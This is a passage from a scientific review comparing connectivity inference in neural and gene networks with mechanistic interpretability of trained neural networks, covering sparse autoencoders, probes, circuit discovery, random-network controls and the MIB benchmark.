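Das and Fiete's remedy was to suppress the circuit's activity with a simple shared input and sample soon afterwards, before the circuit had settled again. This doesn't require controlling individual neurons. According to Medical Xpress, they suggest that with enough such data, even plain correlation could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to a settled circuit.

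In the simple ring, this works because influence takes time to spread. Suppose the kick sets every cell with *w* = 0.45 to zero. After a tenth of the decay time, neighbours correlate at about 0.04 and cells two apart at 0.001, a ratio of roughly 34 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 once the ring has settled. But both correlations are so small that, even with perfect readings, it would take around 2,000 kicks to have a 50% chance of detecting a real link.

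Yeast researchers used the same principle when they removed transcription factors rapidly and looked for early responses. But most of the perturbation data in earlier sections came from cells that had hours or days to adjust, which allowed indirect effects to build up. Perturbing the whole cell would be harder, and since sequencing destroys the cell, each measurement would need a new cell.

### Do real circuits operate in the difficult range?

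The bias matters more when feedback is strong, and some evidence suggests that feedback in real brains is strong. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* fitted network models to brain recordings and obtained a recurrence of about 0.82, where 1 is the limit of stability. A model with a recurrence of 0.1 could match only two of the three statistics that describe how neurons vary.

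A method can recover the connections of a simulated network accurately when its assumptions fit. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) reports misclassifying under 1% of connections in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, under ideal conditions. Das and Fiete address what happens when the model is wrong, so this result doesn't contradict their argument.

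How well the wiring can be recovered also depends on the circuit's operating state. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, simulated 512 neurons in 64 small modules, varying the strength of excitation and the background noise. They inferred connections with a form of transfer entropy, which, like Granger causality, measures how much one neuron's past helps to predict another's activity. Reconstruction was generally best when the neurons neither all fired together nor fired mostly because of noise, though this pattern was weaker in highly modular networks. When neurons interact too little, their activity doesn't reveal the wiring, and during global bursts, direct and indirect influences look alike. Gene expression data similarly fail to reveal a regulator's connections when the regulator hardly varies, as with Lrp in *E. coli*.

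### Using fast timing to separate direct links

Some newer methods try to avoid the bias without perturbing the circuit. *Inferring effective neuronal circuits via network flux counting* (2026) counts transitions between a circuit's states instead of fitting one regression to all the data. The method is meant for strongly coupled circuits, where regression becomes unstable, and its accuracy falls gradually when important inputs go unrecorded. Its largest demonstration so far is on a simulated network of 100 neurons.

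Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, provide a more general theory. They write the correlations at each frequency ω as

C = GΛG†, where G = (I − V)⁻¹ = I + V + V² + …

Here *V* holds the effective strength of each direct connection, Λ describes the noise that drives each cell, and † swaps rows and columns and takes complex conjugates. *V* covers direct connections, *V*² routes through one other neuron, and so on. Each extra step smooths and delays the signal, so direct connections produce the fastest peaks in the correlation between two neurons. In the simple ring, an extra step multiplies the signal by w/√(1 + ω²). With *w* = 0.45, this factor is 0.45 for very slow fluctuations and 0.045 at ω = 10.

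At high enough frequencies, the direct connections between neurons *i* and *j* dominate their correlation, even if much of the network is unrecorded. An unrecorded neuron that drives both cells contributes only through two connections, so its effect fades faster as frequency rises. Wakhloo and Mizera tested this on 200 neurons from a simulated network of 1,000, recorded for 5.6 hours, and concluded that a network's connections can be recovered from its activity.

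The earlier warning still applies despite their result. The theory requires steady activity without strong collective patterns, whereas Das and Fiete found the worst errors in circuits that generate such patterns. The theory also assumes that fluctuations from outside the network are independent across cells, unless the model includes the shared inputs. And it requires precise measurements of very fast changes, which gene expression data lack.

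Timing can also improve the rule ARACNE uses for gene networks. *Super-Selective Reconstruction of Causal and Direct Connectivity* (2021) likewise discards the weakest link in a triangle of correlated neurons, but only when the delays fit an indirect route or a shared source. If a signal takes 2 milliseconds to get from neuron 1 to neuron 2 and 3 more to reach neuron 3, a weak correlation peak between 1 and 3 at 5 milliseconds may reflect the indirect route. A peak at 2 milliseconds is too early for that route, so the link would be kept. ARACNE has no delays to check, so it deletes the real direct link in the feed-forward loop.

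Without timing information or a perturbation, a model can predict neural activity well and still have the wrong wiring. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) infers connection weights that statistically resemble real synapses, yet the model can still predict a neuron's activity after most of its inputs are deleted. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two brain areas that are always active or quiet together. Recordings of their overall activity can't show whether one drives the other or each drives both areas. Building known biology into the fitted models improved their predictions under perturbation, much as lists of transcription factors and binding motifs help determine the direction of links between genes.

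## Reconstructing the mechanisms of trained neural networks from their activations

As with the simulated microprocessor, researchers can record everything that happens inside a trained artificial neural network. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation. A researcher with a copy of the network can read every activation without noise, look up every weight, change any unit and run the same input again, a level of access that biologists do not have to a living cell.

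Even so, nobody can read off how a large network arrives at its answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a paradox, because complete knowledge of the low-level arithmetic does not automatically give an understanding of what the network is doing. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide that understanding by identifying the internal steps behind a network's behaviour. Many of its methods start from recorded activations alone, much as gene network inference starts from expression data.

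### Recovering the weights

The connection weights are often easy to recover. A unit's total input *z* is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so a linear regression of *z* on those outputs returns the weights. For example, if z = 2a − b, an input with a = 1 and b = 0 gives z = 2, the weight on a, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 gives z = −1, the weight on b. Many networks replace negative totals with zero before passing them on. A researcher who can see only the unit's output after this step can still run the regression on the inputs where that output is positive.

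If *a* and *b* correlate at 0.999, noise in *z* causes errors in the estimated weights about 22 times larger than if *a* and *b* were uncorrelated. Without noise, two recordings are enough to determine the weights, as long as the ratio of *a* to *b* differs between them.

But suppose that *a* and *b* are equal for every input in the data. Then z = a, and the weights (2, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all fit perfectly, as does any other pair that adds up to 1. More data of the same kind can't help, because regression recovers weights only for the directions that the data cover. The pairs give different predictions only when *a* and *b* differ. If an experimenter forces *a* to 3 and *b* to 0, the three pairs give z = 6, 3 and 0, respectively.

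Noise gives biologists some chance of telling apart the effects of two genes under the same control, because the genes still fluctuate a little independently. Units in a neural network that compute the same thing lack this independent variation.

Researchers can sometimes recover much more than one layer of weights. In *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) simulated assemblies of thousands of neurons and trained a model to predict their activity. From the activity alone, they recovered the connections, neuron types, signalling functions and, in some cases, hidden outside stimuli. In a trained artificial network, however, the weights are already available, so the harder questions are which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what those parts compute.

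### Units that copy each other

A common tool for the second question is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. To test whether a language model represents the tone of a film review, a researcher might record a list of activations *h* for each review and fit

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

where the list of weights *w* and the constant *c* belong to the probe. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

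Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output Y always equals X. A probe can read X perfectly from either unit. At least four mechanisms produce these activations. The table shows what Y would be under each mechanism when an experimenter forces one unit to a new value.

| Mechanism | X = 1, A forced to 0 | X = 1, B forced to 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
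|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y copies B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Y copies A, the network never uses B, even though a probe on B is perfect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the "or" case. Interpretability researchers often propose a circuit, a subset of units and connections that they think produces a behaviour, and test it by switching off everything else. Here the circuits with only A, only B, and both A and B all pass the test. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the real network then outputs 1 while that circuit predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 in the same way rules out the circuit with only A.

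If one of the candidates is exactly right, testing further interventions can only shorten the list of circuits that fit. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a language model compensate for a part that researchers remove. Similarly, a second activator can hide the loss of a gene.

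### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations can fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

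They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for interpretations that assigned every unit a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. They found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that might carry out its steps. XOR can be computed as "one or the other, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested each match with an interchange intervention, in which they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen units' activations with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.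 This is the more troubling result, because these explanations had passed a test based on interventions.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, perhaps because the extra tasks left less spare capacity for alternatives.

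These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count as different even if one merely adds an unnecessary unit to the other, and the same algorithm counts twice if it fits two sets of units. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so the data can rule out few explanations. The team also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three units each, so the result is weak evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

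### Choosing the units

Méloux and colleagues could at least start from the network's own units. Biologists have a similar advantage, because everyone who studies a given bacterium uses roughly the same list of genes. But in a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually look instead for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that a person can interpret. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations. These directions can overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others.

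*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to look for features. Researchers can start with a concept and search for the part of the network that represents it, as in probing, or split the network into parts and then work out what each part does.

The most popular tool for splitting activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second neural network that rewrites each list of activations *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

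h ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Σ zᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

As in the lasso, the penalty sets most of the zᵢ to zero. A newer version, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest values. The dictionary usually contains many more features than the layer has units.

SAEs rely on the assumption that the network uses the sparsest description, which can be wrong. Suppose a network represents red, blue, square and circle as four perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input is a coloured shape. One dictionary could contain those four features, and another could contain the four combinations "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. But a red square needs two active features in the first dictionary, with a total penalty of 2λ,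 and one in the second, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combinations, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

Overlapping directions create a further ambiguity because different sparse combinations of the same features can produce the same activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this identifiability problem "a stubborn issue" for SAEs. One remedy it describes is to adjust the language model so that its activations fit a fixed dictionary with little overlap. This largely preserves the model's performance, but the resulting explanation applies to the altered model rather than the original.

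Researchers can also use a list of features to build a co-activation graph, the closest equivalent of a gene co-expression network. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) selects features that rank among the five most active for at least one word or word fragment in a prompt, and links those in neighbouring layers whose activity rises and falls together over the prompt. It then removes groups of linked features to see how the model's predictions change.

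Gene co-expression networks often weight their links instead of dropping those below a threshold. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes a widely used program that gives each link the weight |r|^β, where *r* is the correlation. With β = 6, a correlation of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.26 and one of 0.4 gets 0.004. This suppresses weak correlations, but neither weighted nor thresholded graphs can show which strong links are direct. Removing a whole group of linked nodes shows that the group affects the output, but doesn't verify the links inside it.

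### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

If SAEs found a network's true features, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

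Features come in no particular order, so the researchers paired those of one SAE with those of the other in the way that made the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the directions that detect the features and once using the directions that write them back. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

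Among nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in another SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features, although features found by more SAEs were easier to interpret on average.

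Agreement depends heavily on the settings. Longer training increased it, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with the standard penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common, so the 30% figure applies to a large SAE of one particular type, not to SAEs in general.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) suggests that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

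The unstable features also tended to lie in regions of the activation space that did reappear between runs. Similarly, two people can draw perpendicular axes in different directions on the same sheet of paper and still describe the same plane. Gene modules can likewise be right when many of the links inside them are wrong. By pooling distinct features from several runs, Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs that explained as much of the variation in activations.

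*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, because two runs that disagree can't both have found the true features. But agreement doesn't prove that the features are true, since in the example of coloured shapes, every run could learn the same four combined features. Similarly, GRNBoost2's retina networks agreed with each other far better than with outside evidence.

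*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good functional behaviour in an SAE does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

### Random networks as controls

Researchers often judge SAE features by how easily a language model can explain them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this measure reflects anything the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They randomised some copies completely, and in others kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or word fragment) at the network's input. As a further control, they gave a trained model new random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the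 token appeared.

For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model read examples of text that activated the feature and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature. The AUROC was similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially in the largest models, but close to chance when the inputs themselves were random.

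The likely reason is that a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. Each token always enters as the same numbers, so it remains recognisable, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, but not in random ones, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract.

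The study therefore shows that an easily explained feature need not reflect anything the network learned. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say so. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish between whether a feature makes sense to a person, whether it is faithful to the mechanism, and whether it is useful in practice.

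*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies a similar control to probes. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many networks with random weights. If *B* is the number of random networks, the P-value is

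(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible P-value is about 0.01.

For film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a well-known language model, did much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions. The other layers may still contain that information, but much of it was already present in the tokens, so the test provides no evidence that the network computed it.

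Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to 38% after the names passed through randomised layers, while the trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

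These controls resemble the shuffling test that Larsen and colleagues applied to *E. coli*, but they can go further because biologists, though able to shuffle expression data, can't grow a cell with the same parts and random regulation.

### MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that, like the DREAM contests, scores submissions on data the entrants can't see. In one track, methods search for the circuit behind a behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The benchmark replaces all activity outside a proposed circuit with activity from an altered sentence, and calculates

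f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

where *m* is the strength of the model's preference for the right answer. If the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference, *f* is 1. The final score is the average distance between *f* and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a circuit they had specified in advance, which gave them a true reference network. The table shows the AUROC for finding that circuit's connections, followed by the distance scores on two ordinary models.

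| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2, names | Llama 3.1, names | Llama 3.1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – |

The information flow routes method links two parts of the network if the output of one closely resembles the input of the other, without changing anything in the network. The two EAP-IG methods estimate how the answer would change if a connection carried its value from the altered sentence. Exact edge patching makes each of these substitutions.

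On the known circuit, the purely observational method did as well as EAP-IG-inputs and somewhat worse than EAP-IG-activations. On the ordinary models it did far worse, and in three of the eleven combinations of model and task it was worse than random. Some of that gap comes from the scoring. The EAP-IG methods select connections that matter when activity from an altered sentence replaces the original, and the benchmark makes the same kind of replacement to score them. MeanDifference had a similar advantage in CausalBench.

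Exact edge patching scored well on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many at once. The first should be easy to check, and the second is a familiar problem in gene knockout experiments. Whatever the cause, a good distance score does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections.

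Methods in the other track look for the features that represent a particular concept. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, some part of it should represent the carry. Replacing that part with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. None of the methods reliably found a part that behaved this way. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not contain a "carry the one" variable, or may represent it in a more complicated way than the methods allow.

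Other concepts were easier to find. One task replaces what the model represents about a city's continent, country or language, and checks that only the chosen attribute changes. For continents in the model Gemma 2, replacements made with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its directions from examples of the concept, had the intended effect 75% of the time, averaged over layers. The figure was 66% for ordinary units, 64% for SAE features and 48% for the whole list of activations. Across the benchmark, SAE features generally did no better than ordinary units.

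This is a serious result for SAEs, because their purpose is to provide better units of analysis. But researchers have to specify the concept in advance to use DAS, and the benchmark tests only concepts they already had in mind, so it can't measure how well SAEs reveal unexpected ones.

In a later contest built on MIB, entries that combined several circuit-finding methods did well, reproducing one of DREAM's main findings (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). On a measure of how much a circuit contributes to correct answers (higher is better), the best combination scored 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2, against 2.30 for the best existing method, and 1.88 against 1.63 in Qwen 2.5. Another successful entry resampled the data and discarded connections whose effect changed sign, much as TIGRESS keeps regulators that survive resampling. The contest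 was far smaller than DREAM5, with three teams in this track, and most of the combined methods were variants of one technique. DREAM5's results suggest that combining more varied methods might help more.

### Interventions, weights and harmless disagreement

The most direct reply to these problems is to treat activations as a source of hypotheses and test each one by intervention. Anthropic researchers did this in their 2025 work on circuit tracing. They drew a graph of the features active for a single prompt, then changed some of those features in the original model to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted. A false link based only on correlation should usually fail such a test.

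A successful intervention doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, as the 159 matches for XOR show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods of this kind can, in general, find an algorithm even in a random network. The risk is greatest when the rule that translates activations into the algorithm's steps is very flexible, because the rule can then do much of the computation itself. Interventions are therefore most convincing when the researcher fixes the rule in advance and tests it on new inputs.

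Another reply is to use the weights. This resolves the earlier regression example, because we can read off that the weights are 2 and −1. Some researchers now try to split the weights, rather than the activations, into meaningful parts. But we can't tell from the weights alone which connections matter in practice. If z = 5c + a and *c* is zero for every realistic input, the largest weight has no effect on the network's behaviour.

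In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) make small random changes to the weights of one component at a time, and measure whether changes that harm the model's overall predictions also harm its prediction of a particular token. If so, the component probably helps to predict that token. The result is a table with components along one side and tokens along the other.

Wang and colleagues compare this table with gene expression data. Biologists group genes that respond together to changing conditions and infer that they share a function, a principle known as "guilt by association". Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a small language model's 16 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Their map separated tokens by type, such as the beginnings and ends of words, and revealed a previously unnoticed structure for predicting spaces. The map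 looked much the same in four models trained from different random seeds.

This is encouraging, although broad groups are easier to identify than a mechanism. One overall pattern, whether the heads generally promote or suppress a token, accounted for 95% of the variation at the end of training. Like genes in a module, components that respond together may share a function without any controlling the others.

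The last reply is that having several valid explanations may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it.

The argument works when the explanations match on everything the user cares about. The weights (2, −1) and (1, 0) are equally good for predicting *z* as long as *a* and *b* remain equal. Their predictions differ when a new kind of input makes *a* and *b* differ, or when somebody removes *b* from the network. Having several explanations is therefore often acceptable for monitoring a model on familiar inputs, but usually not for predicting how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting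 the whole set of explanations that fit, which would at least show where they differ.

### Which limits of gene network inference carry over

Other comparisons with biology have also been optimistic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that cells and genes must once have seemed hopelessly complex, and argues that researchers could fully reverse-engineer neural networks with comparable effort. The record of gene network inference suggests a more specific comparison, taking the limits of inference one at a time. This comparison is based on argument, because the experiments on neural networks were done for other purposes.

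| Limit in gene networks | In trained neural networks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and dropouts | Disappears | Software returns exact activations |
| mRNA is a poor guide to protein activity | Disappears | Later units receive the activation itself |
| Too few samples | Mostly disappears | Running more inputs is cheap |
| Unknown direction of links | Disappears between layers | Within one pass, earlier layers affect later ones and never the reverse |
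| Feedback | Weakens | A language model's own text returns as input, but researchers can record it |
| Hidden common causes | Weakens | Researchers can record every unit but often analyse only some |
| Indirect links that look direct | Weakens | Weights settle the matter for units, but correlated features can still mislead |
| Regulators that hardly vary | Weakens | Researchers can write new inputs if they know what to vary |
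| Redundant regulators | Carries over | Other parts can compensate for a removed one |
| Unreliable reference networks | Carries over for features | Nobody has a list of the true features |
| Rankings that depend on the test | Carries over | Exact edge patching did well on one measure and worse than random on another |

The choice of features can reintroduce hidden common causes, even when the researcher has recorded every unit. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, and whatever it leaves out may drive two of its features at once. A graph of those features would then contain a false link between them.

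Regulators that hardly vary are also still a problem in neural networks, even though new inputs are easy to run. A unit may respond only to a rare phrase, as RhaR does to rhamnose. If the phrase appears on average once in every 10 million tokens, a sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. The unit would then appear inactive in the recordings, even though the weights show that it exists.

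Redundancy may be a greater obstacle in neural networks than in cells, because a neural network can contain identical components that ordinary inputs never distinguish. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports redundancy in a model trained on gene expression, and cites another study's finding that attention in such models captures co-expression rather than unique regulatory information. Even a correct map of such a model's mechanisms might therefore not describe the cell's.

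Full access to a neural network helps least with the lack of a reference to check results against. RegulonDB is incomplete, but its entries rest on agreed kinds of experiment. Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's output, but they have no agreed experiment for testing whether it is the right unit to describe. They can train a model to contain a known circuit, as Mueller and colleagues did, but methods that recover that circuit may not work on networks that nobody designed, just as ENNET and KBoost succeeded on simulated gene networks but not on *E. coli*.
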